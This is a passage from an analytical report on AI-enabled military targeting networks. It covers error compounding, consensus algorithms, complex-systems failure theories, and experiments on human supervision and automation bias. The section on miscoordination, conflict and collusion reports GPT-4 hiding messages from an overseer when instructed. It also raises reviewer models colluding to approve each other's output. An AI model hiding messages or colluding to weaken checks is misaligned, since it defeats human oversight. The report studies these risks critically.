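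A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first detector's. If it has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate and examines only the 5,090 alerts, it confirms about 90 of the real targets and only about 250 of the false ones, so about 27 per cent of the remaining alerts are true. However, the two checks together miss ten real targets instead of five. If the second check makes exactly the same errors as the first, it confirms every alert and the share of true alerts stays at 1.9 per cent.

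Most pairs of checks fall in between. In the table, "half shared" means the second check repeats the first one's result in half of the cases and is independent of it in the rest.

| Checks made | Real targets flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Second check, errors independent | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| Second check, one-tenth shared | 91 | 724 | 11% |
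| Second check, half shared | 93 | 2,622 | 3.4% |
| Second check, errors identical | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Much of the gain is lost when the two checks share only a tenth of their verdicts, as the figure falls from 27 to 11 per cent. A small dependence between the checks can therefore matter more than a fair improvement in either of them.

Such dependence is common. An analyst who looks at the same blurred picture as the detector may make the same mistake, such as taking a tractor for a launcher. Two programs trained on similar images may fail on similar objects. An error in a database can affect every check that uses it, as outdated shared data reportedly did before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A radio receiver is a better second check on a camera, because the things that make camera images misleading, such as shadows and paint, don't affect radio signals.

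Buyers could test for shared errors fairly easily. If two checks each raise false alarms on 5 per cent of harmless objects and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 25 of every 10,000 harmless objects. If their errors are identical, both will be wrong on about 500. The test has to run both checks on the same objects, because separate error figures for each component, such as those that a SAPIENT sensor declares when it registers, don't show how often both are wrong together, even if the figures are accurate.

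### Chains of steps

Each step in a chain does a different job and depends on the previous step being right, whereas a second check repeats an earlier judgment. In the truck case, detection, tracking, fusion, ranking and navigation form a chain of five. If each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). Ten such steps would all be right only 60 per cent of the time. For a chain of five to reach 95 per cent, each step has to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

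Shared errors make a chain of steps more reliable, although they make checks less effective. If all five steps fail on the same difficult cases, such as those in thick fog, the whole chain is right 95 per cent of the time. If no two steps ever fail on the same case, the figure is 75 per cent. The 77 per cent estimate, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst possible result and rather pessimistic for steps that tend to have trouble with the same cases.

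The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way. Suppose a reviewer at the end catches four out of five wrong results. Of every 100 cases, about 23 are wrong, and fewer than five of these get past the reviewer. If the reviewer also rejects 5 per cent of the correct results, about four are lost, which may be acceptable. But the reviewer needs some information that the chain didn't use. An officer who sees only the finished track and the ranked options can find a bad ranking but has little chance of finding a bad detection.

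Feedback can do more than review because it brings new data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's work as a loop in which its actions affect what it observes next, and it uses the new observations to revise its plan. A drone blown off course by gusts can correct itself long before it reaches its destination. In such a loop, the error in a single step matters much less than whether later corrections outpace new errors.

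The speed of the loop limits what it can correct. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a quadrotor drone's flight controller runs about 200 times a second, its route planner runs about ten times, and its three-dimensional map updates about twice. The planner can therefore make five plans from the same version of the map. In that half second, a truck driving at 54 km/h moves 7.5 m. This delay is harmless for most purposes, but other parts of a military network update far more slowly, and a list of protected buildings may go months without an update.

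Feedback can correct an error in a chain only if it arrives before the action becomes irreversible. Navigation errors can be corrected for most of a flight, but assessment after a strike can only prevent the next mistake. The 77 per cent figure also gives every error the same weight. A bad ranking may waste a missile while a bad detection may kill a family, so two chains with the same figure can do very different harm.

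### How machines reach agreement

In a peer network, the machines have to agree on shared values such as the time, a meeting point or the position of an object. *Consensus* algorithms do this without a centre. Each node repeatedly moves its own value some way towards its neighbours' values. If node i holds the value xᵢ, the update is

new xᵢ = xᵢ + ε × (the sum of xⱼ − xᵢ over all neighbours j)

where ε, the *step size*, sets how far the node moves in each round. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, set out a general theory of such algorithms, including what happens when links fail or messages arrive late.

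Three nodes in a line hold the values 0, 3 and 6, and the step size is one third. The first node's only neighbour is the middle one, so it moves up by a third of the difference, from 0 to 1. The middle node is 3 above one neighbour and 3 below the other, so the two adjustments cancel and it stays at 3. The last node moves down from 6 to 5. After one round the values are 1, 3 and 5, and after two they are about 1.7, 3 and 4.3. Each round cuts the remaining disagreement by a third, and after nine rounds all three values are within 0.1 of the average, 3.

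If a link also joins the two end nodes, every node is a neighbour of the other two. The first node then moves by a third of 3 + 6 and reaches 3. The others also reach 3 in that round, so the extra link cuts the number of rounds from nine to one.

Information travels only one link per round. In a line, news from one end must pass through every node in between, and each node blends it with its own value. Mathematicians measure how well a network spreads information by its *algebraic connectivity*, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix. This matrix is a table that records which nodes are linked and how many links each one has. Algebraic connectivity shows how fast the most persistent pattern of disagreement fades, and *Optimization of convergence rate via algebraic connectivity* (2019) uses it as a lower bound on the speed of agreement. It is 1 for a line of three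 nodes, 3 for a triangle, and 0 for a network split into two unconnected parts, which can never agree with each other.

Long lines of nodes reach agreement extremely slowly. With the same step size, a line of ten nodes takes about 21 rounds to halve its most persistent disagreement, and a line of 100 takes about 2,100. More links generally help, but their placement can matter more than their number. Olfati-Saber's *Ultrafast Consensus in Small-World Networks* shows that algebraic connectivity can rise a thousandfold or more without adding links or nodes. In a *small-world network*, a few links between distant nodes replace links between close ones. Such links are harder to make between real drones, because reaching a distant drone takes more transmitting power or a clear line of sight.

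A larger step size speeds up agreement only to a point. If the three nodes in the line hold 0, 6 and 0 and use a step size of 1, their next values are 6, −6 and 6, then −6, 18 and −6, and the swings keep growing. Late messages can cause similar swings, since each node reacts to values its neighbours no longer hold.

Consensus also has a serious weakness in that a single stuck node can pull every other node to its own value. Suppose the first node in the line is stuck at 0, while the other two start at 3 and 6 and follow the rule. Both drift downwards, and after 30 rounds they are within 0.1 of zero. The same happens in a connected network of any size, because the values can only stop changing when every working node holds the average of its neighbours' values. No working node can then be higher or lower than all its neighbours, so the highest and lowest values in the network must both belong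 to the stuck node. All the nodes therefore hold the stuck node's value.

Engineers sometimes use this effect on purpose, to make a group follow a leader. It is dangerous when the stuck node is a broken sensor or a drone under someone else's control. The operator would see all the drones agree, which looks reassuring, even though they have all adopted the same wrong value. Some versions of the algorithm ignore the most extreme values from neighbours before averaging. This limits the damage but may also discard the reading of the one drone that detected something the others missed.

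### Dividing the work by auction

Robots can agree on a number more easily than on who does which task. Many general methods for dividing up tasks are based on auctions. Each robot bids for a task, usually based on how quickly or efficiently it could do it, and the best bid wins. The survey *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022) describes some methods in which one robot acts as auctioneer and others in which the robots work out the winner among themselves.

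*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes a simple auction without an auctioneer. Each robot keeps a table of the highest bid it has recorded for each task and which robot made it. It calculates its own bids from its distance to each task and claims the best task for which it can beat the recorded bid. It sends the changes in its table to its neighbours, which pass them on. When a robot receives a higher bid for its task, it gives the task up and bids for another the next time it plans. A fixed rule settles ties, so two robots with equal bids don't both keep the task.

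More advanced versions let each robot claim a whole route of tasks. If a robot loses one task, it also gives up every later task on the route, because their value depended on the earlier stops. The best-known method of this kind is the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that the algorithm guarantees an assignment without conflicts but treats the tasks as independent. The original version also handled only tasks that one robot can do alone, according to *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-robot Task Allocation for Multi-object Transportation with Infeasible Tasks* (2024). A job that takes two robots at once therefore needs a different method.

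An assignment without conflicts can still be poor. For example, suppose a straight road has sites to inspect at kilometres 0 and 3, and robots at kilometres 2 and 5. Both robots bid for the site at kilometre 3. The robot at kilometre 2 wins because it is only 1 km away, so the other has to travel 5 km to the remaining site. Together they cover 6 km. If they had swapped sites, each would have travelled 2 km, and the last inspection would have finished much sooner.

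The guarantee also depends on messages getting through. If the two robots can't communicate, both go to kilometre 3 and nobody goes to kilometre 0. The same can happen on a larger scale when jamming cuts a swarm in two. Software alone can't prevent this, because neither half can receive the other's plans. Designers can fix the division of work in advance, which makes the system less flexible, or accept some duplication. Duplication does little harm when the task is to photograph a bridge, but it can do serious harm when the task is to attack something.

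### The growth of messages

When each of n machines sends a separate update to every other, as in the swarm example earlier, a round requires n(n − 1) messages, which is 6 for three machines, 600 for 25 and 9,900 for 100. On a radio channel that carries 1,000 messages a second, a round takes 0.6 seconds for 25 machines and almost ten seconds for 100. In those ten seconds, the truck travels about 150 m. By then the first messages of the round are out of date, and any correction a machine sends adds to the queue. An overloaded drone network in Ukraine is a wartime example of the general problem.

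Cutting links may not reduce total traffic. A line of 100 machines needs only 198 messages per round, but it takes about 2,100 rounds, or more than 400,000 messages, just to halve the disagreement that fades most slowly. With all-to-all links and a suitable step size, the same machines reach the exact average in a single round of 9,900 messages. Splitting a swarm into groups, with a few links between them, is a compromise between these extremes. Robots can also send only what has changed, as in the auction described above, which helps most when little is happening. In a fight, many things change at once, so traffic peaks when delays are most harmful.

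### When an opponent chooses the errors

All these calculations treat errors as random, with fixed rates, but in war an opponent tries to cause them. Suppose someone places 1,000 decoys among the 100,000 objects, and each decoy fools either check as often as a real target would. The two independent checks from the earlier example now also confirm about 900 decoys as targets, and the share of alerts that are true falls from 27 to 7 per cent. Both detectors still distinguish ordinary objects from targets as well as they did before, so repeating their original tests could produce the same scores.

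The rates can also change without any action by an opponent. A detector trained on summer pictures may raise twice as many false alarms in snow. If the rate for each check rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the share of alerts that are true after two independent checks falls from 27 to 8 per cent. Users might not notice, because measuring the new rate means checking many alerts against the truth, and during a war it can be hard to establish reliably what a destroyed object was.

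The models also treat each object as permanently either a target or not. A truck that carried a rocket launcher yesterday may carry vegetables today. Yesterday's label would then be wrong even though the analyst made no error, and neither the sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate covers this kind of mistake.

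## Theories of complex systems: how separately sound parts can fail together

A network can do something nobody wanted even when every part passes its own tests. Suppose the tracking program in the truck case keeps a track open for ten minutes after the last sighting, because trucks often disappear under trees. The ranking program treats every open track as a current position, because its makers tested it with a tracker that closed tracks after ten seconds. Both programs work as specified, but together they can send a missile to a stretch of road that the truck left ten minutes earlier. At 54 km/h, the truck would now be 9 km away.

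Multiplying error rates along the chain would not predict this failure, because both programs work as specified. Engineers and sociologists have explained such failures in several ways, and they disagree about whether good management can prevent them.

### Systems with many owners

Engineers usually start from Maier's definition of a system of systems. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998) requires two traits. *Operational independence* means that the parts can do useful work on their own. *Managerial independence* means that they do operate separately, under owners who buy and run them at least partly for their own purposes. An air-defence network qualifies if its radars and missile batteries can and do work alone. A single missile does not, because its motor is useless without the rest. Engineers often add three more traits: gradual development, wide geographic spread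 and *emergent behaviour*, meaning behaviour of the whole that no part shows alone. But Maier rejects geographic spread as a criterion, since a complete air-defence system can fit on one warship.

Separate ownership helps explain how the ten-minute gap could arise. The tracker's owner may have a good reason to lengthen the tracker's memory and no duty to tell the owner of the ranking program. Maier concludes that when the parts are highly independent, a central designer can design only the interfaces. The designer can include the time of the last sighting in the message format but can't make another owner's software use it.

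For the same reason, the whole network is hard to test. Ten components form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, any of which might interact badly. If each component's owner releases one update a month, the network changes about every three days, so it will have changed several times by the end of a two-week trial. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* makes a related complaint about the Pentagon, whose traditional test ranges and separate evaluations predate drone swarms and kill webs. Simulation can cover more combinations, but only the interactions that its programmers thought to include.

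Maier also sorts these systems by who is in charge. In a *directed* system, a central manager can make a component act against its own interest. In a *collaborative* one, the centre has to persuade the owners, and a *virtual* one has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. He warned against treating a collaborative system as a directed one, giving the example of a battle-management system shared by several armed services. Procedures that secure cooperation within one service may fail between services, so the builders have less control than they believe. His warning fits CJADC2 fairly well, since auditors found in 2025 that it still had no guiding framework. Ukraine's Delta, with one ministry in charge, should have fewer such problems, although it did not absorb Kropyva. Two cases prove little, and Maier's distinction would lose most of its value if a comparison of many programmes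 of similar size found that shared ownership made no difference to integration problems.

The definition is also somewhat loose. Maier admits that, under the standard meaning of "system", even a personal computer is a system of systems, because its disk drive and monitor are systems too. His two traits narrow the term, but the second is read in different ways. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, takes it to mean management by separate organisations with their own policies and rules, whereas Maier's air-defence example includes separate programme offices within one military. On either reading, the definition excludes a drone swarm that one unit buys and runs as a whole, but its drones can still fail together. Maier's traits are therefore better at predicting trouble between owners than collective failure in general.

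His most useful advice is about what happens when the network breaks up. A well-designed air-defence system can fall back by stages, down to a single gunner with binoculars. This costs more, because the parts must duplicate some of each other's abilities. The 18th Airborne Corps's reported saving in staff may reduce this duplication. If the corps no longer has enough people who can do the work without MSS, its units are less independent than they look on an organisation chart.

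### Normal accidents and the reply to them

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a stronger claim in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them, because they are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, the connections are so fast or direct that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

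At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling. A targeting screen that showed an open track but not its age would mislead an officer in much the same way.

Perrow thought that no organisation could manage a system that was both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central procedures instantly. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds new interactions.

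By this reasoning, joining more systems into a military network and removing delays should produce accidents in which several small faults combine faster than the crew can understand them. MSS has moved in that direction by adopting a common data layer and ending manual copying. Competent analysts could easily disagree about how to classify a kill web, because it multiplies the possible interactions but also has spare sensors and weapons. Perrow regarded available substitutes as a sign of loose coupling.

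Critics often call Perrow's theory vague. In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow defined complexity and coupling poorly and that his theory applies to only a small class of accidents. A long safe record would not refute the theory, because Perrow did not say how often such accidents should happen. To test it properly, researchers would need to score many networks for complexity and coupling before any accidents happened, then check whether those with high scores had more accidents for the same amount of use.

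Other researchers looked for organisations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where jets land about a minute apart on a crowded deck and much of the crew is young and soon moves on. They attributed the carriers' good safety record to constant training, overlapping checks and flexible authority. In busy moments, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. On this view, a targeting crew that regularly practised with stale tracks, and whose most junior analyst could halt a strike, would probably catch the ten-minute gap. Two units with the same software but different habits should then have clearly different accident rates, and if they did not, that would count against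 this reply to Perrow.

Carriers have some advantages that a targeting network lacks. The deck crew can see the aircraft, while an MSS user depends on what the software displays. If the crew waves off a pilot, he or she can circle and try again, so landings are less tightly coupled than they seem, but no one can undo a missile strike on a house. Carrier procedures also change slowly enough for the crew to learn them, which may not be true of frequently updated software.

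Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear forces during the Cold War. These forces looked highly reliable from outside, since no accidental nuclear war had occurred, but Sagan found dangerous near misses and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. This evidence is less decisive than it seems, because one side can treat a near miss as an accident that luck prevented and the other can treat it as a fault that the organisation caught. Records of who or what stopped each one would help to settle the question, but military organisations rarely publish them.

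### Safety as a matter of control

Perrow's accidents usually begin with a broken part, whereas the engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), pays more attention to accidents in which every part works as designed. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because the software mistook a sensor signal, caused by the jolt of the unfolding legs, for touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. More reliable sensors and code would not have helped, because the fault lay in how they were designed to work together.

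Leveson therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators. Designers first state *constraints*, the limits the system must stay within. For each constraint, somebody or something must have the authority to enforce it, an accurate picture of the situation and feedback that keeps the picture accurate. In the invented truck case, one constraint might be that nobody fires at a position more than a minute old. An analyst would then ask who enforces it and how that person learns the position's age. In this case nobody enforces it, and the officer has full authority to refuse the strike but cannot find out how old the position is.

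Her method also examines four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it too early or too late, or leave it in force for too long. An approval that lets a swarm search an area for half an hour is an obvious example of a command that might stay in force too long, and a review of the drones' detectors alone would miss that problem.

The theory implies that military networks are prone to serious failures wherever nothing enforces a constraint or the enforcer lacks feedback, even if the components are excellent. But the theory is hard to test against past accidents, because after almost any disaster an analyst can name a control that was missing or too weak. Leveson's method is easier to test. Before a design is used, one team could study it with her method while another lists how each component might break, and a later trial would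 show which team had predicted more of the real problems. The method does not determine what the constraints should be. A commander may knowingly accept a three-minute-old position when the target is a launcher about to fire, and engineers have no special authority to say that this is wrong.

### Whether narrow parts can add up to general ability

Parts that combine in unplanned ways might also produce new abilities. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which many AI services, each with a bounded task, together cover everything a single general agent could do. One service would develop new services, so the range could keep growing. No service would need aims beyond its own task. Under this model, a military network would become more capable as people add functions, without any component becoming a general agent.

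Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, start from a similar idea but see more cause for concern. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform, and suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. In their example, no agent could produce a financial report alone, but one divides up the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses them, and the first writes the summary. A patchwork could become general without anyone planning it, perhaps suddenly, when someone adds a better coordinating program. People might not notice at once, because they test agents one by one.

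The proposed sign of a patchwork AGI is that a network routinely solves problems none of its members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. A kill chain meets the first condition, since no single component in the truck case could find and hit the truck, but its range is far too narrow to meet the second. MSS covers more fields, including supply and planning, but these are still a small part of what people can do. Tomašev and colleagues don't say how many fields would be enough, and they concede that general ability might arrive gradually, with no clear date, so observers could argue indefinitely about whether it had arrived. Evaluators could run a more modest test by giving a network and its best single component the same varied set of tasks. A small gap in performance would suggest that the network adds little general ability.

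If one model became general before any network of narrower agents did, the hypothesis would be wrong about what comes first. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not yet handle software tasks that take a person three hours. The evaluation group METR has since estimated, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), that the tasks an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can complete half the time would take a person 16 hours or more. This is only one kind of ability, but it makes the single-model route look more plausible than it did.

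People can also be parts of a patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues would count a network as general in a weaker sense if it gave people narrow jobs but set the objectives and coordinated the work itself. An analyst who spends a shift confirming yellow boxes has such a job. In published accounts of MSS, however, commanders still set the objectives, so it does not meet the condition. Whether software starts to choose objectives matters more here than how many people remain in the process.

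Among other safeguards, they propose automatic *circuit breakers* that slow or pause agents when activity rises abnormally. In war, an enemy who learned the threshold could trigger the pause on purpose, and an air-defence network that paused during a mass attack would fail when it was needed. They also expect that a capable system could produce more decisions than people can check, which is already a reasonable worry about targeting.

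### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Researchers who study AI agents now often claim that individually safe agents can form unsafe systems. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) states this directly, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the whole system. The claim is useful only with an account of how such systems fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of failure by the agents' goals and whether their designers want them to cooperate.

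*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American practice of moving right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule of moving left. In 40 simulated scenes, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without this training failed twice. The experiment used old models and rules chosen to clash, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. Drones from two allied countries could fail in the same way if their rules for giving way differed, even if each had passed its own country's tests. The remedy is often a message stating which rule applies, and Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to reduce the problem. Military networks will therefore probably miscoordinate most when links are jammed or there is no time to exchange messages.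 Joint trials with and without jamming could test this prediction fairly cheaply.

In *conflict*, the agents have different goals and fail to find an outcome that would suit them better. Planning programs for two services might both reserve the same tanker aircraft and leave another one idle. Between enemies, the fear is of escalation at machine speed, and most of the evidence for this comes from war games and market crashes. The definition covers any outcome that could be improved for one party without harming another, which includes both an inefficient supply schedule and a war. Almost every real outcome could be improved in this way, so it is hard to imagine an observation that would show conflict to be absent.

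*Collusion* is cooperation that the designers do not want. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. A military network may use one program to check another. If one language model reviewed target summaries written by a second, the two might in principle settle into a pattern where the reviewer objects to very little. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 was told to hide messages from an overseer and succeeded 26 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the model can do so, but not that it would without being told to. Shared blind spots are a likelier explanation for a lenient reviewer than collusion, especially if both programs use the same underlying model. If an unrelated model replaced the reviewer and raised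 many more justified objections, that would show the first reviewer had been a poor check, though not always why.

All three types assume agents with goals, which a vehicle detector lacks. Hammond and colleagues cover other failures under separate risk factors, and one of their experiments involves no conflicting aims. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each round whether it could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Some of the styles, such as humour, invite distortion, so a chain of plain military summaries would probably lose less. But each rewrite lost, on average, only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, so an editor who compared each version with the previous one would have found little to correct.

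## Experiments with people who supervise many machines

When people worry that these networks could fail in unexpected ways, officials usually point to the person who supervises the machines or approves each strike. How reassuring this is depends on whether that person can follow what the machines are doing and notice when they are wrong. Experiments can test both abilities directly.

### One commander and a hundred robots

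DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held six field exercises in mock towns for its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET). Teams sent small drones and ground robots to search the streets and buildings for a high-value target. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the two people who took turns commanding one team's robots at the last exercise, in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

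The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and could not see the real robots. To inspect a building, the commander picked a tactic from a menu. A central program called the dispatcher then chose suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes. The team also wrote mission plans beforehand that could launch dozens of vehicles at once. Because the dispatcher handled most of the coordination, the group would not count as a swarm under Swarmer's strict definition.

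Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates (3.1 per cent, though the paper gives 3.2) reached that level. During a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, when the commander tried to keep as many vehicles as possible in action, the share was 16.2 per cent.

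The number of robots explains less of the overload than one might expect. The shift with the highest share of overload, 9.5 per cent, had only 26 vehicles, all simulated. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the radio network kept failing and the team had fallen back on 30 simulated vehicles. One commander recalled feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher's choices were unreliable and vehicles had to be picked by hand. At another point, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept issuing tasks. "We were flying blind," the commander said. So the automation kept the workload manageable until it failed, which was when the commander had the most to do.

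The 3 per cent figure is rough. Both commanders had helped to build the system and used it for several hours a week, and the study had no comparison group with fewer robots or less automation. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a model's average for visual workload, which could hide peaks. Stress probably raised some of the other estimates by raising the commanders' heart rates. The "100 robots" also included simulated vehicles. After the visitors left, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, at least 12 of them simulated and not necessarily all at once. The next day, more than 100 vehicles had tasks at the same time, but all were simulated.

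Several people shared the work of running the swarm. Adams and colleagues describe safety spotters, people who changed batteries, a colleague who set up the dispatcher, and a team leader who passed on instructions, although IEEE Spectrum wrote that humans can manage such a swarm "single-handedly". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on another OFFSET swarm, lists five human roles. The commander followed the situation, an operator turned the plan into tactics, a "health engineer" watched the network and the individual robots, and two further roles covered work in the field.

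The most serious limit for targeting is that the robots hardly had to identify anything. DARPA put up printed square codes to represent civilians, enemies and clues, and a robot that read a code could look up what it stood for, so no commander had to judge whether a blurred shape was a launcher or a tractor. Adams and colleagues expect that a system with more recognition errors could increase the workload. The study is good evidence that a trained person can direct the movements of many robots, but it did not test whether that person could also check what the robots had found. It may apply better to delivery drones, which Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* mentions as a possible use.

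### Plans written by software

The US Air Force tested a different kind of help in 2025, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software proposed *courses of action*, sequences of steps that would achieve a commander's aim. The Air Force's examples, quoted in ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026), include solutions for long-range kill chains and moving aircraft to other bases.

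The second experiment brought serving personnel and software developers together in Las Vegas for two weeks in the summer of 2025. In the third, in September, six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

ClearanceJobs reports that AI generated solutions faster than people did and with fewer errors, and that its plans could adapt more quickly to unforeseen problems. The title of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* indicates that the AI also produced plausible outputs with no basis in fact. Software can make fewer errors than people and still make errors that people would not. For instance, a language model might book a tanker aircraft that does not exist.

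The Air Force organised the experiments and also announced the results. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, written by Henley for the public affairs office of an Air Force wing, quotes Colonel Jonathan Zall, a programme official, as saying that the second experiment "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Two weeks with prototypes is limited evidence for that claim. Such an experiment can show that software produces plans quickly, but it is harder to show that the plans would work, because without an enemy somebody has to judge them on paper.

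A program that has a lower error rate than a human team but writes many more plans can also leave the officer with more bad plans to find. Suppose the team writes three plans, one of them flawed, and the program writes 90, nine of them flawed. The program's error rate is 10 per cent, against the team's 33 per cent. Reading all 90 plans at two minutes each would take the officer three hours. In practice she would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so the quality of the ranking would matter more than the number of options.

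A more informative experiment would compare the plans that officers choose. Two groups would get the same problem and the same time, but only one would have the software, and judges would score the chosen plans without knowing which group produced them.

### Following advice from an algorithm

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for this bias in a military task. Their study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), appeared in a journal in 2024.

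Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In some rounds they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in others that testing was still under way. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

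People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

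This curve shows how much people relied on advice in general, and automation bias is only part of that. It counts people who corrected a mistake after good advice together with people who were misled by bad advice. Participants also got only about 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which looking carefully at the picture was enough to find the right answer. Across all these trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9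 per cent and the survey group in 9 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent respectively, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. If officers behave the same way, showing them each component's test record would help.

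The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably misleading. According to the paper, the analysis covers only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. However, 702 people with five easy rounds each should have received about 1,560 pieces of AI advice in total, and the paper counts 1,592. The figure therefore seems to include advice that people already agreed with, which would count as rejected because they did not change their answer. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice.

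The comparison between cadets and the public is more convincing, although training may not explain all of the difference. The cadets got 77 per cent of answers right in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, and more of them were men and had studied technical subjects. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues consider the gap unimportant but acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference.

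Neither experiment reproduces what happens to someone who works with a reliable system for months. About half of the advice was wrong, and an army would be unlikely to keep a system with that record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An analyst who has just confirmed 200 correct labels may well check the next one less carefully than a cadet checks the tenth picture. The design also could not measure *errors of omission*, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. In the truck case, such an error would occur if nobody looked at a launcher because the detector had missed it.

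### Approving a recommendation and making a decision

Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they received advice. An analyst who validates a detection in the Maven Smart System normally sees the system's answer before forming their own, because the box marking it is already on the image.

The order matters because approving a recommendation is a different task from making a decision. An officer deciding what to do about the truck asks whether anything on the road is worth attacking, what else she could do and what the downsides of each choice might be. If the software has already recommended a strike, she asks instead whether anything is wrong with it. She needs a reason to refuse, but the evidence for one may not be on her screen. If the best choice is to wait until the truck has left the village, she may never consider it unless the software lists it.

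A supervisor may also lean towards approval out of habit or to avoid blame. A refusal holds up the unit and she may have to justify it, while an approval looks like normal work. Experimenters could test how much the timing of the advice matters by giving it to half of the participants before they see the aircraft and to the other half afterwards.

A reviewer who sees the machine's label before looking at the picture will probably also share more of the machine's errors than one who looks at the picture first, which makes her less useful as a check. In the earlier calculation, a second check lost much of its value even when it repeated just a tenth of the first one's verdicts. Whatever the law means by human control, a person's approval is a decision in practice only if she has her own information, real alternatives and enough time to weigh them.

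### How much time a reviewer has

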